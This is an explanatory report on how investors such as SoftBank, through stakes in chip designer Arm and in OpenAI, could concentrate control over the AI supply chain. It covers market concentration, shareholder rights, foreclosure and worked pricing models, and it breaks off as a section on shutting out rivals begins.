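# Owning the chips and the labs: how investors' stakes in chip designers and AI developers could concentrate control

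## The AI supply chain and what a stake in it gives its owner

The AI supply chain consists of the companies that design chips, manufacture them, install them in data centres, and use those data centres to train AI models. Most of these companies are separate businesses that buy from one another, but a few investors now own stakes in several of them. SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company, is the clearest example. It owns about 86% of Arm, the British company whose processor designs are used in nearly all smartphones and many servers, and about 13% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also hold shares in AI developers that use their chips or rent their data centres.

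SoftBank's stakes in Arm and OpenAI might let it get OpenAI better chips than other developers can buy, or make trouble for companies that depend on Arm and compete with OpenAI. Google is one of these companies, since it builds server processors on Arm's technology and trains its own models. SoftBank might also have a say in how OpenAI trains and releases its models, or it might have no influence and simply own an asset that rises and falls in value. How much control it has depends on how badly companies at each step of the supply chain need what companies at the previous step sell, and on what rights come with the shares.

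### From instruction set to AI model

The chain begins with an instruction set, the list of commands that a processor understands. Programmers compile, or translate, their software into the commands of a particular instruction set, so a company that switches to another has to recompile and retest its software and sometimes rewrite it. Arm owns one of the two main instruction sets for servers, and Intel and AMD use the other, x86.

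Arm sells chip designers two main kinds of licence. An architecture licence lets a company design its own processor cores, the parts of a chip that carry out instructions, for Arm's instruction set. The other kind lets a company use cores that Arm has already designed in its own chips. Customers pay for the licence and usually also pay a royalty on each chip they ship. In the year to March 2026, Arm took in $2.31 billion from licences and $2.61 billion from royalties.

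The designers turn cores into complete chips. MediaTek, Samsung and Xiaomi do this for phones, according to Arm's annual report. Amazon (Graviton), Microsoft (Cobalt) and Google (Axion) do it for their own data centres. Arm has recently begun selling complete chips too, so it now competes with some of its licensees.

Few of these designers own a factory. Most send their designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan's TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* explains that the memory stores data and feeds it to the chip's compute engines at high speed. The packaging joins the memory and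 the logic into one unit.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and the main kind of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced logic. A designer short of chips that year was therefore more likely to lack memory or packaging than logic wafers. Epoch AI also estimated that memory made up 63% of these designers' component spending at the end of 2025, up from 52% in early 2024.

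Finished chips go to the owners of data centres. The largest are the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run computing on an enormous scale and rent much of it out as cloud services. Newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, rent out mainly AI chips. Both supply the next step in the chain with compute, the processing power to train and run models.

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, buy that compute and sell access to the models. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that have huge numbers of chips, but the labs have to share them with the rest of the business. Epoch's median estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI's compute at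 the equivalent of 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million and Anthropic's at 1.19 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

### CPUs and accelerators

An AI server contains two kinds of processor, and the difference between them matters for understanding what SoftBank owns. The central processing unit (CPU) handles varied tasks, such as running the operating system, fetching data and assigning work. An accelerator is built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is largely multiplying big tables of numbers. It does thousands of these multiplications at once but is poor at almost everything else. Nvidia's accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which began as chips for drawing images. Google's are tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designed for AI from the start. The OECD notes that the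 line between GPUs and such custom chips is blurry, and that the high upfront cost of custom chips has mostly confined them to the largest technology firms.

Nvidia leads in accelerators, but Arm matters too, because a group of accelerators needs a host CPU in the same machine to supply it with work, and that CPU is increasingly an Arm design. Futurum's *Arm Q4 FY 2026* mentions Google's TPU systems, which now come with Arm-based hosts, and Nvidia's own Arm-based CPUs.

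Arm's share of servers depends on what one counts. AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, a summary of Arm's latest results, reports that Arm's management put its share at the top hyperscalers at 15% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025, and expects over 60% by the end of 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they cover only its best customers. For the whole market, Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* gives figures from the research firm IDC, in which Arm-based machines brought in over 45% of server revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and x86 machines 52%. Those figures count the full price of each machine, including any expensive Nvidia GPUs installed alongside an Arm CPU. Accelerated servers of all kinds brought in over 70% of revenue that quarter, so the 45% probably overstates the share of the world's server CPUs that are Arm designs.

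According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, the hyperscalers' own Arm-based CPUs closed off a significant part of Intel's market. Buyers who stay with x86 have two suppliers to choose from. AMD held 35.5% of x86 server processors in the third quarter of 2026 (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*), and Intel held nearly all the rest. Arm therefore faces real competition for new server customers, but a company that has spent years building its own Arm-based chips and software would find it much harder to leave.

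### How concentrated each step is

The economist Piyush Akimitsu has put most of the chain on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to measure concentration. To compute it, one squares each firm's percentage share of a market and adds the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by a market's index score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

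Most of the figures below come from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, with data to July 2026. The table uses Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for accelerator shipments in the last quarter of 2025, and an estimate by Epoch AI for the ownership of AI chips.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 74%, three firms | 2,030 | Market in 2025 | Akimitsu |
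| EUV lithography machines | 100%, ASML | about 10,000 | Sole maker | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip manufacture | about 90%, TSMC | not available | World production | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, largest of three firms | 4,174 | Market in 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | Market in 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Accelerators | 65.5%, Nvidia | about 4,800 | Computing power shipped by five designers | Voronoi |
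| Cloud services | 63%, three firms | 1,410 | Revenue in 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI chips in data centres | 71%, five firms | not available | Computing power owned, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI models | 19%, largest firm | about 1,150 | Use through one platform, July 2026 | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu gives a single firm a much higher share of accelerators, about 86%, but the support for this figure is weak. The text cites a 2021 report on the chip supply chain, which predates ChatGPT, while a note to the table attributes the number to unnamed analysts. The 65.5% figure has a clearer basis. Voronoi counts chips by computing power, in H100 equivalents, and gives Nvidia 2.96 million in the quarter, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Squaring the five firms' percentage shares and adding the results gives the index of about 4,800, which is about as concentrated as a market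 split equally between two firms. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) likewise puts Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026.

Part of the gap may come from what each figure counts. Google makes TPUs largely for itself, so a measure based on sales to outside customers misses many of them. Computing power is also an imperfect measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which uses the same H100 unit, warns that this measure is based on specifications on paper and that most of the group's estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. About two-thirds seems the better figure for all AI chips, and a higher share is plausible for chips available to companies that don't design their own.

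The low scores at the bottom of the table need to be read with as much care. Akimitsu's figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many different models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI has around a billion users. The figure for cloud services includes storage and ordinary business computing as well as AI. When Epoch counted only AI chips, it found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) describes every layer of the chain as increasingly concentrated, which may be closer to the truth than the cloud and model scores suggest.

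Despite these doubts, Akimitsu's main finding holds that concentration is far greater among the suppliers of chip components and machines than among the labs. This limits what the investors can do. None of them controls TSMC or ASML, and even Nvidia has to secure packaging from TSMC and memory from three manufacturers. A high concentration score does not prove that a firm has power, either. As Akimitsu notes, citing the economist Carl Shapiro, a firm can have a large share because it is efficient. Its power depends on whether its customers can buy elsewhere.

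Nvidia earned $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue from data centres in the quarter it reported in November 2026 (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (2026), the investor Tomasz Tunguz attributes $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue to hyperscalers, which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's. The other $47.5 billion came from newer cloud companies and frontier labs, which he says build no competing chips and need Nvidia's financial backing. An investment by a supplier could matter most among these dependent customers.

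### What a stake can carry

Market shares don't show who owns whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations. One company may supply another, invest in it, own it outright or do several of these at once. The links can also form a loop, as in circular financing, where a supplier invests in a customer that spends much of the money on the supplier's products. But public documents often omit the terms of private deals, and what a shareholding gives its owner depends heavily on those terms.

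A shareholder's rights fall into two groups. Cash-flow rights are claims on profits and on the value of the company. Control rights are powers over decisions. People tend to assume that the two come in equal amounts, so that 13% of a company means 13% of the say. Lawyers can divide them in almost any way the parties agree to:

- Ordinary shares usually carry one vote each and a claim on whatever remains after the company has paid everyone else. Some companies issue a special class with ten or more votes a share, often to founders.
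- Non-voting shares carry the claim on value without the vote.
- Preferred shares put their holder ahead of ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company or it closes. Investors in young companies commonly hold them and often negotiate vetoes along with them.
- Warrants give the right to buy shares later at a price fixed today. Until the holder uses them, they carry no votes.

Other powers need not depend on how many shares an investor owns. A board seat lets a director vote on hiring and firing the chief executive and see confidential plans, although the director owes a duty to the company, not to the investor who chose them. A veto lets an investor block listed decisions, such as a sale of the company or an issue of new shares. A supply contract can give leverage to a company that owns no shares. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents most of its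 compute on long-term cloud contracts. A lab committed to one provider for years cannot quickly get out of that provider's terms. Contracts can also divide revenue. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its products that Microsoft hosted, but it has received none since a renegotiation in April 2026.

Suppose a lab named Tarn is worth $100 billion. An investment group that also owns a chip designer pays $13 billion for 13% of Tarn, all in non-voting shares. A cloud company pays $5 billion for 5%, in preferred shares, on the condition that Tarn must get the cloud company's consent before signing a compute contract above $1 billion with any other provider. Tarn's founders and staff own the remaining 82%.

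If Tarn's value rises to $150 billion, the investment group gains $6.5 billion and the cloud company $2.5 billion. If Tarn decides to move half of its training to a rival cloud, the cloud company can stop it, while the investment group has no vote and no right to be told beforehand. The cloud company, with 5%, has far more power over this decision than the investment group has with 13%, which is the opposite of what a reader would infer from a table of shareholdings.

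The influence a stake gives its owner also depends on how the other shareholders vote. Even if the investment group's 13% carried full voting rights, the group would lose every ballot on which the founders and staff voted together. If the other shares instead belonged to thousands of small holders, and only half of all votes were cast, the group's 13% would make up 26% of the votes cast. Under UK company law, changing a company's constitution requires 75% of the votes cast, so 26% would be enough to block a change.

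SoftBank's power over Arm is easier to judge. With 86% of the shares, it can elect the directors and reach the 75% threshold on its own. Arm lists among its risks that SoftBank's interests may conflict with those of its other shareholders, who have some protection because Arm's directors must act in the interest of the company as a whole. SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI could resemble that of either of Tarn's investors, depending on its terms.

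### Integration and foreclosure

Vertical integration means that one owner holds successive steps of a supply chain. Google comes closest to this in AI. It designs TPUs, runs the data centres that house them and trains models in Google DeepMind, but it relies on outside manufacturers to make the chips. At the end of 2025 Google held more AI computing power than any other company, a lead that Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. In partial integration, a company owns part of a supplier or customer. SoftBank combines the two forms, as it controls a chip designer and holds a minority stake in a lab.

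In either case, competition authorities worry most about foreclosure. A supplier forecloses when it harms rivals of its own business by refusing to supply an input, degrading it or overcharging for it. Arm, for instance, could deny a licence to a company that competes with OpenAI, offer it worse terms or give it new core designs a year late. Whether this would be profitable for SoftBank depends partly on its share of Arm's and OpenAI's profits.

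For Arm, price is probably the least of these threats. Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics: when the price of an input rises by a small percentage, the cost of the finished product rises by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. If a royalty makes up 1% of the cost of a server, doubling the royalty adds only about 1% to that cost. Arm's royalties do seem to be small. Its customers ship over 10 billion chips in a quarter, according to AlphaSense, and its royalties in the first quarter of 2026 came to $671 million, or around seven cents a chip. That average covers everything from door locks to data centres, so the royalty on a server chip must be far higher, but a server also costs far more than a door lock. Losing the licence, or waiting for it, would hurt a rival much more than a higher royalty. Price matters more with Nvidia, because accelerators make up a large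 part of the cost of an AI data centre and their price alone can decide whether a lab can afford to compete.

Supporters of joint ownership argue that an investor with stakes in both chip designers and labs can fit the chips to the models and finance a build-out that separate companies would find too risky. Those who fear foreclosure answer that such an investor will eventually use its control of the chips to disadvantage labs it does not own. Others worry less about prices and competition than about power. They argue that ownership could let a handful of shareholders decide how the most capable AI models are built and used, even if every lab can still buy the chips it needs.

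## The case for owning chip designers and AI labs together

SoftBank has spent about $100 billion on chip designers and OpenAI since 2016, roughly two-thirds of it since September 2024. It did not start with a plan to combine them. When it bought Arm, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, Masayoshi Son, talked mostly about the billions of small connected devices that would need Arm's processors. OpenAI was then less than a year old and had nothing to sell.

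### How SoftBank assembled its holdings

| Holding | What it does | SoftBank's share | How SoftBank got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Designs processors and licenses its instruction set | about 86% | Bought it for $32 billion in 2016, listed it in September 2023 |
| Graphcore | Designs AI accelerators | all | Bought it in July 2024 at an undisclosed price |
| Ampere | Designs Arm-based server CPUs | all | Bought it for $6.5 billion, completed in November 2025 |
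| OpenAI | Trains and sells AI models | about 13% | Invested $64.6 billion between September 2024 and October 2026 |
| SB Energy | Builds power plants and data centres | controlling stake | Developed it within the group, with later outside investors |

In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for up to $40 billion. The two dropped the deal in February 2022, after the US competition authority sued to block it and the British and European authorities began in-depth investigations. SoftBank then listed Arm in New York at $51 a share, valuing it at about $54 billion, and kept around 90%. Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, told analysts in early 2026 that Son was not interested in selling "one share" of the company, according to MarketBeat.

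Graphcore and Ampere brought engineers who had already completed chips. Graphcore, a British company, had struggled to sell its accelerators against Nvidia's. Ampere, an American company, makes server processors that use Arm's instruction set. In SoftBank Group's *Q3 FY2025 Global Conference Call Q&A* (2026), Arm's finance chief, Jason Child, credited Ampere with five completed designs, including a 512-core chip for running AI models. Arm had less experience preparing a whole chip for manufacturing because it had mostly left that stage to its customers.

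The stake in OpenAI cost far more than the two smaller chip designers. SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion by February 2026, when it agreed to add $30 billion in equal payments on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. According to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the price was based on a valuation of $730 billion for OpenAI before the new money. SoftBank has since made all three payments. *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (Singh, 2026) reports that SoftBank valued its shares at $99.6 billion at the end of September, just before the last payment, when they had cost it $54.6 billion. The $45 billion gain is on paper, since OpenAI is still private and SoftBank has not sold the shares.

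To help pay for them, SoftBank sold its entire holding in Nvidia for $5.83 billion in October 2025 (Jiji Press, *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit*, 2025). The holding was only about 0.1% of Nvidia and gave SoftBank no influence over it, but SoftBank still gave up shares in the leading maker of accelerators to buy more of a company that rents accelerators.

The data centres came last, in January 2025, when SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a $500 billion programme of data centres in the United States, with Son as chairman. Stargate has turned out to be a label for many separate projects. SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said in February 2026 that SoftBank and OpenAI aim in principle to invest equal amounts, that Oracle leads some projects on its own, and that shareholders' money covers around 20% of a project's cost on average, with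 debt covering the rest.

SB Energy expects to build, own and run an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Singh. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI also leases a SoftBank-backed data centre in Texas. It owns shares in SB Energy, in which it and SoftBank each invested $500 million in January 2026. SoftBank is SB Energy's parent company and also owns part of OpenAI.

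### What Son wants, and how much he controls

Son's stated goal is artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields. When he announced the latest investment in OpenAI, he called the lab "a clear leader" and promised to speed up its research "while advancing our own ASI strategy". In June 2026 he told shareholders that SoftBank would concentrate on AI models, chips, infrastructure and robotics, according to Xinhua's *SoftBank's CEO outlines 4 pillars to drive AI expansion*. The Thai news site RYT9 reported that he wants SoftBank to be the world's top provider in all four by a wide margin.

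Son, then 68, also said he meant to stay in charge for another 10 to 15 years. He had previously planned to retire in his sixties, according to The Business Times' *SoftBank’s Masayoshi Son scraps plan to retire in his sixties* (2026). How SoftBank uses its holdings may therefore depend on one man's judgement well into the 2030s.

Son can make most of these decisions without much opposition. He is SoftBank's largest shareholder, with roughly 30% of its shares, or somewhat more counting the companies that manage his family's assets. Under Japanese law, a merger or a change to a company's articles needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If holders of 80% of the shares voted, Son's 30% would be 37.5% of the votes, enough to block such a proposal. He does not have a majority, so the other shareholders could in theory outvote him on ordinary matters, including the choice of directors.

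Son's control over Arm is much greater than his financial interest in it. He owns 30% of SoftBank, which owns 86% of Arm, so he has a claim on about 26% of Arm's value. But as long as he leads SoftBank, he directs how it votes the whole 86%, and he also chairs Arm's board. SoftBank has far less power over OpenAI. By the same calculation, Son has a claim on about 4% of OpenAI's value, and probably slightly more, because he also has a personal interest in Vision Fund 2, the SoftBank fund that holds the OpenAI shares.

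Some people hold several posts in the group. Rene Haas signs *Message from Arm CEO* (2026) as Arm's chief executive, a director of SoftBank Group and chief executive of SoftBank Group International. He also became SoftBank's vice chairman on 1 December 2026, under an arrangement described in TechPowerUp's *Arm CEO Rene Haas Affirms Long-Term Commitment to Lead Company's Next Phase*. His new agreement with Arm runs to 2033.

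Supporters can cite Haas's two roles as an example of coordination without a merger. He decides what Arm designs, and he also knows what SoftBank plans to build and how much computing its data centres will need. But he has duties to both companies, and their interests can differ. If Arm designed a chip cheaply for OpenAI at SoftBank's request, SoftBank might gain while the investors who own the other 14% of Arm lost. As a director of Arm, Haas would have to refuse a deal that was bad for Arm.

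### Designing chips for the models that will run on them

Son has been much clearer about what he wants SoftBank to own than about why owning one of these businesses should improve another. Child has given a more practical explanation. He told analysts in February 2026 that every chip depends on many suppliers, and that the more of them SoftBank owns, the sooner they can agree on one standard and build to it. He said that working with outside partners costs more and takes longer, and that "cost is an issue, but speed is probably even more of an issue".

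Chip designers have to guess what AI models will need, because a new accelerator usually takes two years or more to design and manufacture. In that time, labs may change how their models store numbers, how much memory the models use and how often the chips have to exchange data. If the designers guess wrong, expensive parts of the chip sit idle. A lab could tell the designers its plans, but it may hesitate if they also work for its competitors.

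Google has employed both chip designers and AI researchers for longer than any other AI developer. It has used its TPU chips since 2015 and trains its Gemini models on them. The number format bfloat16, which its researchers developed for TPUs, is an example of what this makes possible. A standard 32-bit number uses 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its scale and 23 for its digits. Bfloat16 keeps the sign and scale bits but cuts the digits to 7 bits, so each number takes half the memory.

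This works because training tolerates rounding far better than numbers that are too large or too small to represent. It also saves space on the chip. The size of a multiplying circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles, so Google's engineers could fit many more of these circuits into the same area. Finding this compromise required knowing both what training could tolerate and how much chip area each bit required, and Google employed people with each kind of knowledge.

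More recently, the models have helped design the chips. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations in Gemini's training, which shortened the training by 1%. Because the training is very expensive, even 1% saves a lot of money.

Alibaba has a structure similar to Google's in China. Its T-Head unit designs accelerators, its cloud business runs them, and its researchers train the Qwen models. It also has a reason to integrate that Google lacks, because US export controls limit which Nvidia chips it can buy.

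Google's experience only partly supports the argument. Nvidia, Intel and Arm all adopted Google's bfloat16 number format, so labs without their own chips could soon use it too. Google also relies on outsiders, including Broadcom, which helps it design TPUs. Integration may make a lab's computing cheaper or better suited to its models, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little hardware, train models that compete with Google's best.

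Common ownership can also solve a bargaining problem. Suppose a chip designer must spend $500 million to develop an accelerator for one particular lab. The chips would be worth $900 million to that lab and $200 million to anyone else, so together the two companies could gain $400 million. But once the designer has spent the money, the lab can offer just $300 million, and the designer will do better to accept than to sell elsewhere. A designer that foresees this will not develop the accelerator. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A single owner of both companies would go ahead, since that owner would not care how the companies divided the $900 million.

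Holdings like SoftBank's would not be enough in this example, because an investor with 86% of the designer and 13% of the lab would bear $172 million of the designer's $200 million loss and receive only $78 million of the lab's $600 million gain. A contract that fixed the price before the work began would solve the problem without any shareholding. OpenAI seems to have preferred a contract for its own accelerator, which it is developing with Broadcom, a company outside the SoftBank group.

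### How much a single owner could save

Economists have a standard version of Child's complaint about the cost of outside partners, called double marginalisation. When a supplier and its customer each add a markup, the final price can be so high that both would earn more if it were lower.

Suppose one chip designer sells to one AI company, which sells access to its model. At a price of p, the public buys Q = 100 − p units. Each unit costs the designer 20 to supply, and the AI company has no costs apart from what it pays the designer, w per unit. The AI company earns most by charging a price halfway between w and 100:

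p = (100 + w) / 2

It then sells (100 − w)/2 units. The designer can predict this, so it chooses the w that maximises its own profit:

(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2

The best choice is w = 60. The AI company therefore charges 80 and sells 20 units. The designer earns 40 on each, or 800 in total, and the AI company earns 20 on each, or 400. Together they make 1,200.

If the two merge, the combined company bases its price on the true cost of 20. It charges 60, sells 40 units and makes a profit of 1,600. The owner makes more money and the public pays less, so competition authorities often count this effect in favour of a merger between a supplier and its customer.

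SoftBank has not merged Arm with OpenAI, however. Suppose instead that the designer owns a share s of the AI company, which still sets its own price. The designer now maximises its own profit plus its share of the AI company's profit:

(w − 20) × (100 − w)/2 + s × (100 − w)²/4

The designer's best price becomes w = (120 − 100s)/(2 − s). With s = 0.13, the designer charges about 57.2 and the AI company about 78.6. The table's last column gives the public's benefit, which is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

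| Arrangement | Designer's price | Final price | Units sold | Joint profit | Benefit to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate companies | 60 | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 200 |
| Designer owns 13% of the AI company | 57.2 | 78.6 | 21.4 | 1,254 | 229 |
| Merged company | 20 (internal) | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 800 |

A merger cuts the final price by 20, while a 13% stake cuts it by only 1.4. The designer has little reason to lower its own price further, because it bears the full cost of any cut and gets back 13% of what the AI company gains.

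SoftBank's position is slightly different because it is an investor in both companies. If it ran the designer entirely for its own benefit, it would value a dollar of the AI company's profit about 15% as much as a dollar of the designer's (0.13/0.86). The final price would then be about 78.4, hardly any better. The designer's other shareholders would pay for part of the price reduction without sharing in the benefit.

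The companies could also get the whole gain through a contract, without joint ownership. If the designer charged 20 per unit plus a fixed fee of 1,000, the AI company would set its price at 60, earn 1,600 and keep 600 after the fee. Both companies would earn more than when each added its own markup. Arm already does something a little like this, charging a licence fee at the start and a small royalty on each chip. Joint ownership of Arm and OpenAI would therefore probably lower the price of AI very little.

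Nvidia's markup is a more promising target, since data centre operators spend so much on accelerators. Its gross margin, the share of revenue that remains after production costs, has been above 70% in recent years. Google avoids much of that markup by designing its own chips, called TPUs, although it still pays the margins of Broadcom and TSMC. SoftBank could offer OpenAI a similar saving if it had an accelerator good enough to replace Nvidia's.

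The example has only one designer and one AI company, so it cannot show whether a merged company would treat rival labs worse, which is the main objection to such mergers.

### Scarce supplies, a rival to Nvidia, and money

Joint owners also hope to get scarce supplies before others do. A chip designer has to commit to orders for memory and packaging long before it sells any chips, and it can safely order more if it knows a lab will buy the chips. A lab that shares an owner with the designer might also get the first chips.

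But SoftBank owns neither a foundry nor a memory manufacturer, so its chips would need the same scarce components as everyone else's. Child mentioned shortages of wafers and high-bandwidth memory when he explained why Arm would not announce new chips early. According to AlphaSense, Arm's managers acknowledged in November 2026 that AMD had bought capacity and had long-standing relationships with suppliers, while Arm was still working with its suppliers on long-term needs. A newcomer may well have to wait longer for parts than the companies it hopes to replace.

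SoftBank has more to offer in electricity and buildings. Arm's managers cited a forecast that data centres worldwide will face a 38-gigawatt power shortage through 2028. The 8-gigawatt Ohio campus would equal about a fifth of that shortage, though SB Energy may not finish it in time to help. SoftBank has also agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an investment firm with stakes in more than 45 companies in data centres and related infrastructure. Goto described it as an indirect pipeline to those companies.

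A potential rival to Nvidia is probably the most attractive part of the case for anyone outside SoftBank, because more competition in accelerators could lower costs for every lab. Arm's first complete chip, the Arm AGI CPU, will not provide that competition because, despite its name, it is an ordinary kind of server processor. Haas lists its uses as general cloud computing, working alongside accelerators, and running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It competes mainly with processors from AMD and Intel, and a data centre that buys it will still need accelerators.

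The amounts are also small next to Nvidia's. Arm's managers expect up to $2 billion in revenue from the chip over the two years to March 2028, less than 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026. They expect a gross margin of 30% to 40% on the first version, rising to more than 50% later. Haas forecasts annual chip revenue of more than $15 billion by the year to March 2031, but Nvidia's data-centre business already takes in more than $15 billion every two weeks.

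With help from Graphcore and Ampere, Arm is developing an accelerator, paid for by SoftBank, that could challenge Nvidia more directly. That would be awkward for SoftBank, because Nvidia builds its own server processors on Arm's technology and its royalty payments to Arm are growing quickly. Arm has already angered some licensees by selling chips of its own.

The last argument is that frontier labs have to pay for computing long before they know what their next model will earn, and few investors can commit tens of billions of dollars to one private company. SoftBank provided about three-quarters of a roughly $40 billion OpenAI funding round in 2025, when it was plausible that nobody else could have paid. That claim is hard to maintain now, because OpenAI had other options by 2026. In the round it announced that February, Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank promised $30 billion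 each.

Supporters could answer that SoftBank's money came with fewer conditions. Amazon and Nvidia want OpenAI to use their clouds and chips, whereas SoftBank had little to sell it in 2025. Such an investor might help a lab stay independent of its suppliers. This argument has weakened as SoftBank has started building data centres for OpenAI to lease and Arm has started selling chips. SoftBank also borrowed much of what it invested, so it may not be able to keep the shares as long as Son would like.

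### How integrated SoftBank really is

Most of these benefits depend on the companies working together, and in early 2026 they did so only to a limited extent. SoftBank had begun to report Arm, Ampere and Graphcore as one segment, AI Computing. When an analyst asked whether management or operations had changed, Goto said the new segment was a matter of accounting presentation and did not directly affect either (SoftBank Group, *Q3 FY25 Investor Briefing Q&A*, 2026).

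Goto was also asked about coordination between OpenAI and the chip, data-centre and robotics businesses. He expected them to become "organically connected over time" through conversations among their managers. He could not say for certain whether all of them had ever met together, but said some of the leading companies were talking directly to one another. This coordination is much looser than at Google, where chip designers and model researchers work for the same chief executive.

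The chip designers have a financial link with SoftBank. Under an agreement for technology licences and design services, SoftBank paid Arm $178 million in the quarter to September 2025, $200 million in the next quarter and $209 million in the quarter to September 2026. Arm's total revenue in that last quarter was $1.44 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*). SoftBank therefore accounted for about 14.5% of Arm's revenue that quarter and 27% of the $773 million that Arm earned from licences and related services.

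Excluding payments from its owner, SoftBank, Arm's licence revenue still rose by about two-thirds over the year, from roughly $337 million to $564 million. But SoftBank's payments are large enough to matter, and they differ from income from a licence sold to Google or Amazon because SoftBank chooses to fund the work, controls the company that does it and hopes to profit from the resulting chips. According to Child, each stage of the agreement pays for a newer version of an accelerator. Once the chips are on sale, Arm would earn royalties and sales revenue from them instead of design fees.

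The link between these designers and OpenAI is much harder to find. In the February call, an analyst asked Child whether the accelerators were for Stargate. He declined to give details until Arm had working samples and orders that customers could not cancel. Neither he nor Goto named OpenAI as a user of Graphcore's or Ampere's chips. Child did say that Arm was working closely with SoftBank and OpenAI on computing for Stargate, and that OpenAI's own accelerator complemented Arm's work rather than competing with it. OpenAI cannot yet be making much use of the AGI CPU either, because Arm plans the first commercial deliveries for the first quarter of 2027.

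OpenAI uses Arm's technology indirectly, because many of the Nvidia systems it rents combine GPUs with Nvidia's Arm-based processors. But other labs can rent the same systems, so OpenAI gains no advantage here from sharing an owner with Arm.

SoftBank also records its OpenAI stake as a financial asset and updates the estimated value every quarter. Investors without much influence over a company normally report their stakes this way, although accounting rules let investment funds do the same with larger stakes. When an analyst asked about OpenAI's user numbers, which were below a reported target, Goto said SoftBank was in no position to comment on the lab's management strategy.

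SoftBank is currently OpenAI's investor and landlord, but there is little sign that it is an important supplier of OpenAI's chips. The Ohio lease may tie the two companies more firmly than the shares do, because SoftBank could sell its shares after a stock market listing, while the lease would still have many years to run. Chips could become another tie from 2027 if Arm delivers its processors on time and OpenAI buys them.

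## The case that such owners will shut out rivals

An owner that gives its own lab better or cheaper chips may also have a reason to keep them from other labs. Competition experts raised this concern in September 2025, when Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI would buy millions of Nvidia's chips. The experts thought the deal could give both companies an unfair advantage over competitors, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI play raises big antitrust issues* (2025). Rebecca Haw Allensworth, an antitrust professor at Vanderbilt Law School, told Reuters that Nvidia would have an incentive to refuse chips to OpenAI's competitors or sell to them on different terms. The campaign group Demand Progress called on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, to investigate.

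Nvidia rejected the criticism, and PYMNTS reported that a spokesperson promised to make every customer a top priority "with or without any equity stake". Nvidia committed a smaller amount, $30 billion, in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round, but the same worry applies to any supplier that owns part of one customer and sells to that customer's rivals.

### Why a monopolist might want the next market

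By the early 1980s an influential group of American scholars had concluded that such fears were mostly mistaken. They argued that a company with a monopoly at one step of a supply chain gains nothing by extending it to the next. Two of them, Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, wrote that there is "only one monopoly profit" to make.

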